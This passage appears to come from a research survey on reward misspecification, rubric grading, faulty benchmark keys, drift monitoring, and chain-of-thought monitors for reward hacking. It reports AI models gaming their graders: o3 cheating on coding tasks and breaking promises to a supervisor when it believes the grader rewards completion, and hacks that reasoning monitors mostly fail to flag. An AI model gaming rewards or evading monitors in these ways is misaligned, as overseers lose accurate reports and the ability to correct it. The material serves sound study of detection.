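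The size of the drop depends heavily on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agrees with physicians slightly less than they agree with each other, recorded the 28-point drop. A judge from the same family as the training judge recorded a drop of only 8 points. When two judges compared science answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model in 1% of decided pairs and the other in 90%. In creative and practical writing, both preferred the trained model. The case against the weighted sum is strongest in medicine, where one missed decision can outweigh everything else in the answer.

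### What the remedies can repair

The all-or-nothing groups give credit only when every criterion in a group is met. In the invented example, suppose the vital criterion and two minor ones form a group worth 20 points, and the other six minor criteria are split evenly between two groups worth 15 each. A short answer that completes the vital group scores 20. If the long answer's six minor points are scattered so that it completes only one group, it scores 15 and loses. If they complete both minor groups, it scores 30 and wins again. Grouping reduces the trade between criteria but doesn't end it, because the group scores are still added together.

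The rewritten version also gives each group a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. A person or a model has to identify that condition. On questions that asked for a survey of research, where breadth is the purpose, the grouped rubric produced slightly lower coverage than the plain sum.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the criteria unchanged but randomly ignores some of them at each training step, typically 30% to 50%. All answers to the same prompt are graded on the same subset, so their scores remain comparable. This is meant to keep a trick aimed at one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, from being rewarded every time. Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens the method. If three criteria reward the same trick and each has an independent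 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%, and it worked better in the paper's experiments.

Late in training, randomly dropping rubric criteria raised the scores given by a stronger judge by up to 3 points on a medical test and 7 on a science one. This slowed the decline in scores but did not stop it. In the largest science run, scores fell 21.5 points from their peak without dropping and 16.4 with half the criteria dropped. This is about what one would expect mathematically. If each criterion is equally likely to be kept, dropping shrinks every criterion's average contribution by the same factor, so the rubric still favours the same answers on average. Dropping criteria makes a loophole harder to learn but cannot supply a requirement missing from the rubric.

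In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find requirements missing from a rubric before training starts. One model writes a deliberately bad answer that passes every criterion. A separate judge confirms that the answer is bad, and another model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact. In one example, a rubric checked that an answer named Paris as the capital of France, and an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The revised rubric also checks the location.

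After up to seven rounds, the repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote in one go. The number of criteria barely changed. Accuracy reached only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible weaknesses without writing out the bad answers. The method depends on the judge that confirms the faults, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric. If that judge also fails to flag an answer that puts an emergency instruction after ten paragraphs of other text, the rubric will continue to allow such answers.

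Fan and Yoon revise the rubric during training instead, using the model's own answers to find loose wording. They also limit the credit for each criterion according to how fully the answer contains the required content and how well the evidence supports it. Their system may clarify a requirement but must preserve its meaning, which stops the rubric from drifting towards whatever the model already does. This rule would also preserve a requirement that was wrong from the start.

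### Credit for guessing

Ordinary tests have a simpler version of the same imbalance. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models state falsehoods with confidence partly because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

If a model has probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and an admission of ignorance earns 0. Guessing therefore never costs anything, however small p is. Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, for some threshold t between 0 and 1. The average score for answering becomes

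p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with 90% confidence gains 0.6 points on average by answering, and one with 60% confidence loses 0.6.

Deducting 3 points for each wrong answer can reverse a ranking. For example, two models might each know 60 of 100 answers. One admits that it doesn't know the rest, while the other guesses and gets 10 of the remaining 40 right. Under right-or-wrong grading the guesser wins by 70 to 60, so a monitor that tracked accuracy would rank it higher. With the penalty, the guesser scores 70 − 90 = −20, and the honest model still scores 60.

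The choice of threshold t depends on what the answers are for, not on the arithmetic. Someone checking a drug dose would want a higher threshold than someone brainstorming shop names. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the benchmarks that already dominate public rankings. They doubt that adding separate tests for false statements would be enough while the main tests still reward guesses. Scoring is only part of their explanation for false statements, some of which they trace to statistical errors that arise in a model's initial training.

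### Wrong keys and faulty tests

Even a sensible scoring rule fails if the answer key is wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, gives a model a description of a bug and a copy of the code. The model proposes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI built this version of SWE-bench in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500.

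OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that faulty tests caused much of the benchmark's remaining difficulty. The company had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One test loaded a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description did not mention. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had repaired three.

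Those faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else and had no inside knowledge would score around 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so further gains were likely to come from inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning showed that it remembered a required parameter from the software's release notes. The benchmark scored this as a success, although the result reflected memory rather than programming skill.

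OpenAI chose those 138 problems because a model kept failing them. This method is good at finding tests that reject correct work, but it would miss tests that accept bad work, just as monitoring rules that are too loose miss bad behavior. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that this audit also looked for tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the 4.1% that an AI-assisted review found. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

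By then the best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%, so the best models must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those passes may have been good fixes that happened to match the tests, and others incomplete fixes that the tests didn't catch, but the score alone doesn't show which.

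These two benchmarks are not unusual. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) automatically audited 168 benchmarks and found critical problems, including wrong answers in the key, in more than a quarter of the tasks examined. The number of errors an audit finds depends on how strict the auditor is, especially when the answer key records preferences. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined the test portion of HH-RLHF, a public collection of human choices between pairs of chatbot answers. One AI judge confirmed 191 wrong labels. At least two of three judges agreed on 118 of them, and all three agreed on 38.

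Checking an answer key against its own source does not help much. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audited tests in which models must apply a written policy to a case. It found that the program that generated the reference answers and the program that replayed them shared errors, so running the calculation again reproduced the mistakes.

A more promising method compares the key with the answers of many models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) adapts a statistical technique from exam design and applies it to 114 models on seven benchmarks. Of the 200 items it ranked as most suspicious, 95% had faulty labels. Benchmark builders had copied some of these errors unchanged from older datasets. Such labels can also enter the data used to train reward models. A model trained on them may learn the wrong answer and get full marks for it, and if enough models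 do so, their answers will no longer conflict with the key.

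## What drift monitoring and anomaly detection can catch

Drift monitoring and anomaly detection flag behaviour that differs from the system's own past or from what someone has accepted as normal, much as comparing an answer key with many models' answers can expose a wrong entry. Both methods are easy to add to almost any system because they don't require knowledge of its purpose. But a fault that was there on the first day is part of the baseline, so if the hiring company's screener has always favoured the wrong applicants, both methods will treat that as normal.

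### What can drift

As before, X is a model's inputs, Y′ the label and Y the target. *Towards Computational Performance Engineering for Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection* (2023) defines concept drift as any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and labels:

P_t(X, Y′) ≠ P_{t+1}(X, Y′)

Several kinds of change could affect the hiring company:

- The inputs change, P(X). The company advertises somewhere new and attracts older applicants. If applicants with the same details are as likely to stay as before, this is covariate shift.
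- The label becomes more or less frequent, P(Y′). In a recession, fewer people quit. If those who stay and those who leave still look the same on paper as they used to, this is label shift.
- The relation of label to input changes, P(Y′ | X). People with long commutes used to leave early, but they stay once the company lets them work from home.
- The relation of target to label changes, P(Y | X, Y′). A rival starts hiring away the best staff, so staying no longer goes with good work.

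The definition above does not cover the rival employer, because Y does not appear in it.

### A stability index that stays at zero

A common drift measure in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI). To compute it, an analyst sorts cases into bands, for example by the model's score, and compares the share in each band now (q) with the share in the baseline period (p):

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

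The index is zero when the shares are the same and positive otherwise. A common rule of thumb in industry is to treat anything above 0.2 as drift (Solozobov, 2026, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*).

The table applies the index to the hiring company's applicants, in the world where good workers leave.

| Average predicted chance of staying | Baseline | Ordinary month | After a new job advert | Contribution to PSI after the advert | Would do the job well |
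|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 30% | 15% | 0.104 | 85% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 0.041 | 65% |
| 80% | 40% | 40% | 65% | 0.121 | 50% |

In the ordinary month every q equals its p, so the index is exactly 0. It will stay at 0 for as long as applicants arrive in the same proportions, even though the screener recommends the band with the fewest good workers. The formula doesn't use the last column, so the index would also be 0 in the world where staying goes with good work and 76% of the top band would do the job well.

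After the new advert, the index is 0.27, which is high enough to trigger an alarm. But the advert has only attracted more people who want a steady job, and the screener may predict how long they stay as well as it did before. An engineer who investigated the alarm would find a harmless cause, reset the baseline and leave the real fault unfixed.

### What labels add

Many drift monitors have to work without labels because labels arrive late. Solozobov puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that monitors without labels watch the inputs and assume that the relation between inputs and labels usually changes when the inputs do. They miss changes in that relation when the inputs stay the same.

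*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this limit. Even an analyst who knows everything about the old inputs and labels, and everything about the new inputs, usually can't work out the model's accuracy on the new inputs without further assumptions. The analyst can do so only if those facts allow just one possible relation between inputs and labels, and they usually allow many.

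For example, a clinic might use a medical test that is positive for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. If half the patients are ill, 60% test positive and the test is right 80% of the time. The next year, 78% test positive. This could be label shift, where the test works as before but 80% of patients are now ill, and the test is right 86% of the time. It could also be covariate shift, where the clinic sees more people of the kind who test positive, but a positive result still means a 75% chance of illness and a negative result a 12.5% chance. Then the test is right only 78% of the time. The distribution of test results is the same in both cases, so the total variation distance between them is zero, and someone who sees only the results cannot tell which shift occurred.

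Garg and colleagues offer a practical method that estimates a model's accuracy from how often its confidence exceeds a threshold. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and text benchmarks. They acknowledge that it, like any such method, must fail for some kinds of change.

Solozobov's experiment shows the blind spot on real records of 1.37 million loans made through the lending platform Lending Club between 2008 and 2018. Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans and followed the later years with four measures that needed no labels, including stability indices for the scores and the inputs. In one version, Solozobov reversed the repayment outcome for up to 25% of loans and left the applications unchanged. None of the four measures changed, because none of them used repayment outcomes. Solozobov presents this result as a check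 on the software rather than a discovery, but it still applies to a lender who has to wait two years to learn who repaid.

With labels, a monitor that compares error rates between periods would detect a quarter of outcomes suddenly reversing. But it would not detect the effect of the rival employer. Suppose the rival recruits the best staff while a loyalty bonus persuades the weakest to remain, so that good workers, who used to stay, now tend to leave. If the same kinds of applicants stay as before, predicted and actual retention still match. The share of good workers among the hires has dropped from 76% to 50%, but even a complete set of retention labels would not show the drop.

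### When an adequate specification goes wrong

Drift monitoring is most useful when a specification stops serving its purpose because an assumption about the world (W in Jackson and Zave's terms) was true during the baseline period and later became false. The monitor can catch this if the failure also alters something in the records.

Hospitals provide good examples because a model's inputs depend on what doctors choose to measure. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. The study used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Its monitor looked for changes in the distribution of a model's predictions and did not use outcomes.

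At one hospital, it detected changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests: BNP, a marker of heart failure, and D-dimer, which helps to rule out blood clots. These changes made the model's predictions worse. Subasri and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, which here is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5. AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The BNP change lowered it by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system, and the D-dimer change lowered it by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases. The model was doing the same calculation as before, but that calculation was based on what test results meant under the old ordering habits.

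The monitor detected no shift when it compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, but with a 14-day window it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19 and Ontario's first lockdown. It detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage.

Updating the model whenever the monitor detected a shift significantly improved its performance during the pandemic. Updating corrects how the model relates inputs to the label, but it takes the label as given. In this study the label counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home to die counted as a survivor. That may be fine for planning beds, but it would be a specification failure if the model were used to decide whom to offer palliative care. The omission had been in the data since 2010, so the drift monitor would have had no change to detect, and every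 update would have trained the model on the same incomplete label.

Choosing a baseline is also difficult. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants were unsure whether developers had set performance baselines at all.

 

With a fixed baseline, the alarm may never switch off. In the Lending Club data, all four of Solozobov's measures exceeded their thresholds every year from 2012, before any tampering, because borrowers and lending standards had changed so much since 2008. A moving baseline avoids this but can miss a slow change if each step is too small to trigger an alarm. Many alarms also turn out not to matter. Solozobov cites a study of working supply-chain models in which every drift test was statistically significant but none of the changes had any practical importance.

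Drift monitoring can also catch a fault that arrives with a new specification, because the baseline was set before the change. For example, a monitor that tracked how often GPT-4o agreed with users would probably have registered a jump after the April 2025 update. But developers update a model to change its behaviour, so a monitor that detects only change will raise an alarm after good updates too.

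### Distance from a trusted policy

The founding experiment on detecting specification failures as anomalies is by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For these they wrote nine faulty rewards of three types:

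- Misweighting: the reward covers the right things but gives them the wrong importance, for example by penalising sharp acceleration too little.
- Ontological: the reward uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as average speed in place of commuting time.
- Scope: the reward measures the right quantity in too small an area, such as speed near a motorway junction and nowhere else.

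In the best-known case, an agent controls a car that has to join a motorway, and its reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small models learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger models stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. To illustrate with invented numbers, if all 21 cars travel at 24 metres per second after a merge, the average is lower than if one car stands still and the other 20 travel at 27, which gives an average of 25.7. Stopping therefore earns a higher reward, even though the people in the stopped car never get to work.

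Five of the nine rewards led to worse results on the true objective. In four of those five, results declined suddenly as the models grew, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. A developer who had tested only smaller models would have had little warning.

They then asked whether a detector could find the bad policies (patterns of behaviour) without access to the true objective. They gave each detector a trusted policy that people had checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. The detector ran the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compared the probabilities that the two policies gave to each action in the same situation. One of the distances they used was the Hellinger distance, which for a set of discrete actions is

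H(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√Pₐ − √Qₐ)²

If the trusted policy would keep the current COVID restrictions with probability 0.9 and tighten them with probability 0.1, and the unknown policy has the reverse probabilities, the distance between the policies is 0.4. Identical policies score 0 and policies with no action in common score 1. The detectors took the mean or range of these distances over a run. The table gives each detector's AUROC, which here is the probability that a random problematic policy gets a higher anomaly score than a random acceptable one.

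| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, misweighting | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, ontological | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, ontological | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

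Jensen–Shannon divergence is another measure of the distance between two distributions. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. Both averages did little better than chance on the merging task with the ontological fault, the one that produced the stationary car. The range did better there and on the COVID task, possibly because a bad policy may differ from a good one at only a few decisive moments, and averaging dilutes that difference. But someone choosing a detector in advance would not have known which summary to use.

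These percentages are also much less precise than they look. With seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, there are only 21 pairs to compare, so 81.0% means 17 pairs were ranked correctly. One author labelled the policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made the task easier than real monitoring.

The trusted policy matters most here because people had approved it. It therefore contained information about their intent that the faulty reward lacked, and could serve as an independent reference. If Pan and colleagues had trusted a policy that parks on the slip road, the same detectors would have given high anomaly scores to the cars that merge. The detectors also measure only how far a policy is from the trusted one, so a much better policy looks just as unusual as a much worse one.

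The insulin task shows that whether a policy counts as misaligned depends heavily on people's judgement of the intent. Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for reducing the patient's health risk but took the true objective to be low cost, for a patient who struggles to pay. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later used the same task with cost in the faulty reward and health as the true objective. A detector could measure how far a policy departs from usual treatment, but could not determine which objective was right.

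### Small changes that lead a long way

Laidlaw and colleagues also explain why comparing actions can miss a serious failure. In their version of the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks almost the same as the normal policy when a detector compares doses, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A detector that compares the situations each policy reaches would find a large difference.

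Their theory starts from how people choose proxies. Designers usually picture ordinary behaviour and pick a measure that correlates with what they want under that behaviour. Among human drivers, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes. The correlation no longer holds when an agent does something human drivers hardly ever do, such as stopping on a slip road indefinitely.

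Let R be the true reward and R̃ the proxy, with correlation r > 0 under some base policy π₀. Let J be a policy's average reward and σ the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. Let χ² measure how far the states and actions reached by a new policy π differ from those of the base policy. Provided that π never does anything that the base policy would never do,

[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · { [J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃)] / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) }

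The further a policy moves from familiar behaviour, the less a given rise in the proxy guarantees about the true reward. If r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation, then at a χ² of 1 the true reward must have risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. At a χ² of 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

Laidlaw and colleagues used these distances as penalties during training. On the insulin task, the base policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and training on the proxy with no penalty reduced it to −599. Training with a penalty on differences in actions gave −74.8, slightly worse than the base policy. A penalty on differences in the states and actions reached gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward.

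The theorem requires a positive correlation under ordinary behaviour. At the hiring company where good workers leave, staying and good work are negatively correlated from the start, so the theorem does not apply, and the screener can do harm without departing from ordinary behaviour.

### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

More recent detectors perform better, partly because they use more than distance from a norm. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) combined several specialised detectors and reached an F1 score of 80.0%, 10 to 15 points above established anomaly detection methods. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught.)

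Comparing transcripts helps models detect cheating. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, collected 517 transcripts of coding agents, of which 249 were honest and the rest contained cheats such as rewriting a test so that it always passes. The best model, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when it judged each transcript alone and 63% when it saw transcripts in groups. The models were also better at identifying the type of cheat when 90% of a group was honest than when only 25% was, so a detector of this kind gets worse at recognising a fault as the fault spreads. The models also tended to miss a cheat if the user in the transcript had accepted the result.

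Comparing a model's answers with its earlier ones can have the same benefit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known bias, such as a bonus for self-praise, in the judge that scored a model's answers. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight set-ups, starting between steps 68 and 478. Monitors that examined one training step at a time missed three of the six. An agent that compared early answers with late ones, without being told about the bias, found all six. Its estimate of when the exploitation started was within 16 steps in five runs and off by 82 steps in the other.

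The judge was biased from the first step of every run. The agent could find the bias only because the model took time to discover it, which left a period of normal behaviour for comparison. In the other two set-ups, the model never exploited the bias, so there was no drift to detect even though the judge was still faulty.

Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, moved further from anomaly detection. They combined eleven public datasets and asked language models to read a task and a transcript and judge whether the agent had really done the task. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.962. The four strongest models with full results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on longer transcripts in which agents used tools than on the other data, though those transcripts also differed in other ways. The models judged each transcript against the stated task and their general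 knowledge of what such tasks are for. This method can reveal that an agent has tampered with a test, but it helps less when the task itself asks for the wrong thing. The main comparison also left out sycophancy, which appears only in the benchmark's multiple-choice questions.

### Unusual and ordinary failures

Drift monitoring and anomaly detection are best at catching new exploits. A car parked on a slip road, a chatbot that says goodbye at every turn and a model that praises its own answers all do something that people, or earlier versions of the system, rarely did. Records from before the exploit began can serve as a reference. But if an engineer includes the new behaviour in an updated baseline, it will no longer count as anomalous.

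When a system uses the wrong label for everyone from the start, no single case looks unusual. The health algorithm that predicted cost scored every patient by the same rule, so no patient's score stood out. Meta's rule on romantic conversations would have produced similar replies across many chats. The only useful baseline for such a fault comes from before the system existed. NHS Blood and Transplant could see that the ages of liver recipients had changed because it had records from before the new scheme. An earlier baseline helps only if the old way of deciding didn't have the same fault. A hospital that already chose patients by their past bills would notice little change after adopting a model that predicts their future bills.

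When a system's failures look normal, anomaly detection may flag the correct decisions. In the hiring example, 85% of applicants in the lowest band would do the job well, compared with 50% in the highest. A manager who ignored the screener and hired from the lowest band would stand out in any report of unusual decisions, and the company might well tell that manager to follow the scores.

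## When the system itself distinguishes the specification from the intent

The health algorithm that predicted cost had no representation of the hospital's purpose in using it, so examining its workings could not have revealed a conflict between cost and need. A language model, however, may infer both what its users want and what earns a high score. The difference may then appear in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, even if its actions alone would not reveal it. A monitor that reads this reasoning would not need a period of normal behaviour for comparison, as a detector of unusual behaviour does.

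METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contrasts newer models with an agent that learned to steer a racing boat in circles, collecting points without trying to win, and that had no general knowledge of what its designers intended. When METR, which tests advanced AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 about a plan it had just written for cheating on a programming task, o3 answered ten times out of ten that the plan did not adhere to the user's intention. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably said that its cheating did adhere to the user's intention.

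METR also wrote a classifier to look for cheating in o3's reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 earlier queries. METR's staff reviewed the 15 highest-scoring cases and confirmed that the classifier had found real reasoning about cheating. They received only ten of the remaining cases, too few to estimate how much the classifier had missed.

### Reasoning under a faulty reward

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measured how much such a monitor misses. They used three open models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. For each of three tasks, they wrote a correct reward and a faulty one:

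- Length: the model follows an instruction within a word limit. The correct reward pays for staying within the limit, the faulty one for exceeding it.
- Judging: the model scores two answers that people liked equally, one from Google's Gemini and one from Anthropic's Claude. The correct reward is highest for an even split, the faulty one for giving Gemini 0.9 out of 1.
- Coding: the model solves a programming problem that has ten tests. The correct reward requires it to pass all ten, the faulty one to pass at least one and fail at least one.

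The researchers trained one copy of each model on each reward. All copies received the same prompts, which stated the intent. An answer counted as a hack if it fit the faulty reward better than the correct one. The monitor, GPT-5.6-luna, read the prompt, the intent and the chain of thought, but not the answer, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated intent.

Copies trained on the faulty rewards hacked in 87% of their answers on average, compared with 5% for the other copies. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the length task, answers could be three times the word limit even when the reasoning before them was mostly about staying within it.

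Yan and Hewitt combine missed hacks and false alarms into a score from 0 to 1:

score = D × √(U₁ · U₂)

U₁ is the share of the faulty-reward copy's non-hacking answers that the monitor leaves unflagged, and U₂ is the share of all the correct-reward copy's answers that it leaves unflagged. D, which is capped at 1, is the share of hacks the monitor flags divided by the share of hacks that the faulty reward caused. Suppose the faulty-reward copy hacks in 60% of its answers and the correct-reward copy in 15%. The faulty reward then caused (60 − 15)/60 = 75% of the faulty-reward copy's hacks. If a monitor flags 30% of that copy's hacks, D = 0.30/0.75 = 0.4. If U₁ and U₂ are both 0.9, the monitor's score is 0.36.

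A second score measures how well the monitor distinguishes the copy trained with the faulty reward from the other copy. It is the share of the faulty-reward copy's reasoning that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of the other copy's reasoning that it does not flag.

The average scores were 0.13 for hacks and 0.17 for the reward. On the judging task, both were about 0.02. A low score doesn't mean the flags were useless, because a monitor that flagged half the reasoning at random would get a reward score of 0.25. On the length task, the monitor flagged at least 30% of the reasoning from each model trained on the faulty reward. A developer who checked twenty transcripts could expect about six flags, which would be good evidence against the reward if the monitor seldom flagged a properly trained model.

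The monitor's instructions also contained the correct intent, an advantage that real monitors often lack. But it could not see the answers, and counting the words in them would have caught every one that was too long.

A stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning contained evidence to find. With the weaker GPT-4.1-mini as the monitor, the average scores were 0.04 and 0.05. The stronger monitor scored better on length and coding but almost no better on judging, where the models rarely mentioned a preference for Gemini in their reasoning. Some coding models stopped reasoning in detail and wrote only short phrases such as "Output code".

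In the length task, the trained models' reasoning contained evidence that the monitor mostly failed to use. When Yan and Hewitt gave this reasoning to untrained models, those models exceeded the length limit in 85% to 93% of answers, which they otherwise rarely did. The reasoning often listed many topics to cover, which leads to a long answer even if the model never mentions length.

For the length task, they also tried removing the word limit from the prompt, so that the faulty reward no longer contradicted anything the model had read. The average score for hacks hardly changed, from 0.21 to 0.19, and the score for the reward fell from 0.32 to 0.23. But the reward score varied widely between models, rising from 0.34 to 0.51 for gpt-oss-120b, which listed more topics, and falling from 0.31 to 0.05 for Nemotron. A monitor can therefore miss a faulty reward whether or not the prompt states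 the intent.

### Training with a description of the reward

Yan and Hewitt then tried to make models write down what the reward favours. During a first training run, they saved answers to 50 separate prompts along with the rewards. Another model read answers to the five prompts with the most varied rewards and wrote eight possible descriptions of what earned a high score. The researchers kept the description that most improved an untrained model's reward when they added it to the prompt.

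They then started training again, adding the description to the prompt for half the answers. When they updated the model on those answers, they left the description out, so the model learned to state the aim in its reasoning without being told. The table gives averages for the three models.

| Task | Score for hacks, before | After | Score for the reward, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
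| Judging | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.82 |

The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%. Models still hacked in 79% of answers, so the method mostly made hacking easier to detect without preventing it.

False alarms also increased. On coding, some of these flags were arguably correct, because the study counted an answer as harmless if the model set out to write faulty code but failed all ten tests. On judging, the flags were mistaken. One description of the correct reward was that it favoured an exact tie regardless of quality, and the monitor flagged reasoning based on this. A person might have been suspicious too, unless they knew that people had liked both answers equally.

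Some descriptions were wrong. One claimed that the correct coding reward favoured code resembling a reference solution and might reject valid alternatives, but the reward only ran ten tests.

Even so, the description may be more useful to a developer than the monitor is. A person who reads that a reward "favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality" can see the problem immediately. An accurate description would have helped less with the health algorithm, because its makers already knew that it predicted cost.

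### Contrasting beliefs about the grader

A model can act on a belief about its grader (whatever scores its answers) without writing the belief down. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two versions reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. In one case where the model reasoned openly, it gave an even number after the user asked for an odd one, because stray data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even numbers.

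Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore measured how much beliefs about the grader change behaviour. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents set the two against each other because a model that learned only the grader's preferences might assume that its developers shared them. The researchers didn't put the preferences in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

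Each copy had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, which it then needed to finish a programming task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version would have broken its promise more often in the second column if it had followed OpenAI's leadership instead of the grader. A test that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports showed the same pattern. Choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, also showed it, though the evidence was mixed on two of the four main coding tests. OpenAI separately found that reasoning about how tasks are graded or overseen increased during capabilities training in o3 and newer models.

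The rise that Højmark and colleagues measured comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. They also had to adjust their documents extensively to get reliable results, so a finding of no effect in another model would be hard to interpret. But the method gave a plausible result on a model that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained to cheat on tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points on one coding choice, compared with 33 before that training.

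The method can show that a model would follow a bad reward, but it can't identify where an actual reward is bad, because the researchers choose the point of disagreement when they write the documents. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the gap during training may indicate that the grader is rewarding something the model takes to be unintended. That would be a warning about the specification, but nobody has yet validated this signal.

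Another approach is to ask the model. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to write a separate report on its own conduct and rewarding that report only for honesty. What the model reports doesn't lower the reward for its main answer. This could help when a model has noticed a conflict without mentioning it, but even an honest report won't include a conflict the model hasn't noticed.

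### The stated reward as evidence

A designer can also build the distinction between specification and intent into an agent. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the agent treat its stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that designers choose rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind. If w is a possible true reward and w̃ is the stated one, then

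P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · V)

V is the average reward, measured by w, that the agent would earn if it followed w̃ in the training environment. A larger β means the designer is better at writing rewards. The agent uses Bayes' rule to infer the possible true rewards from the stated one.

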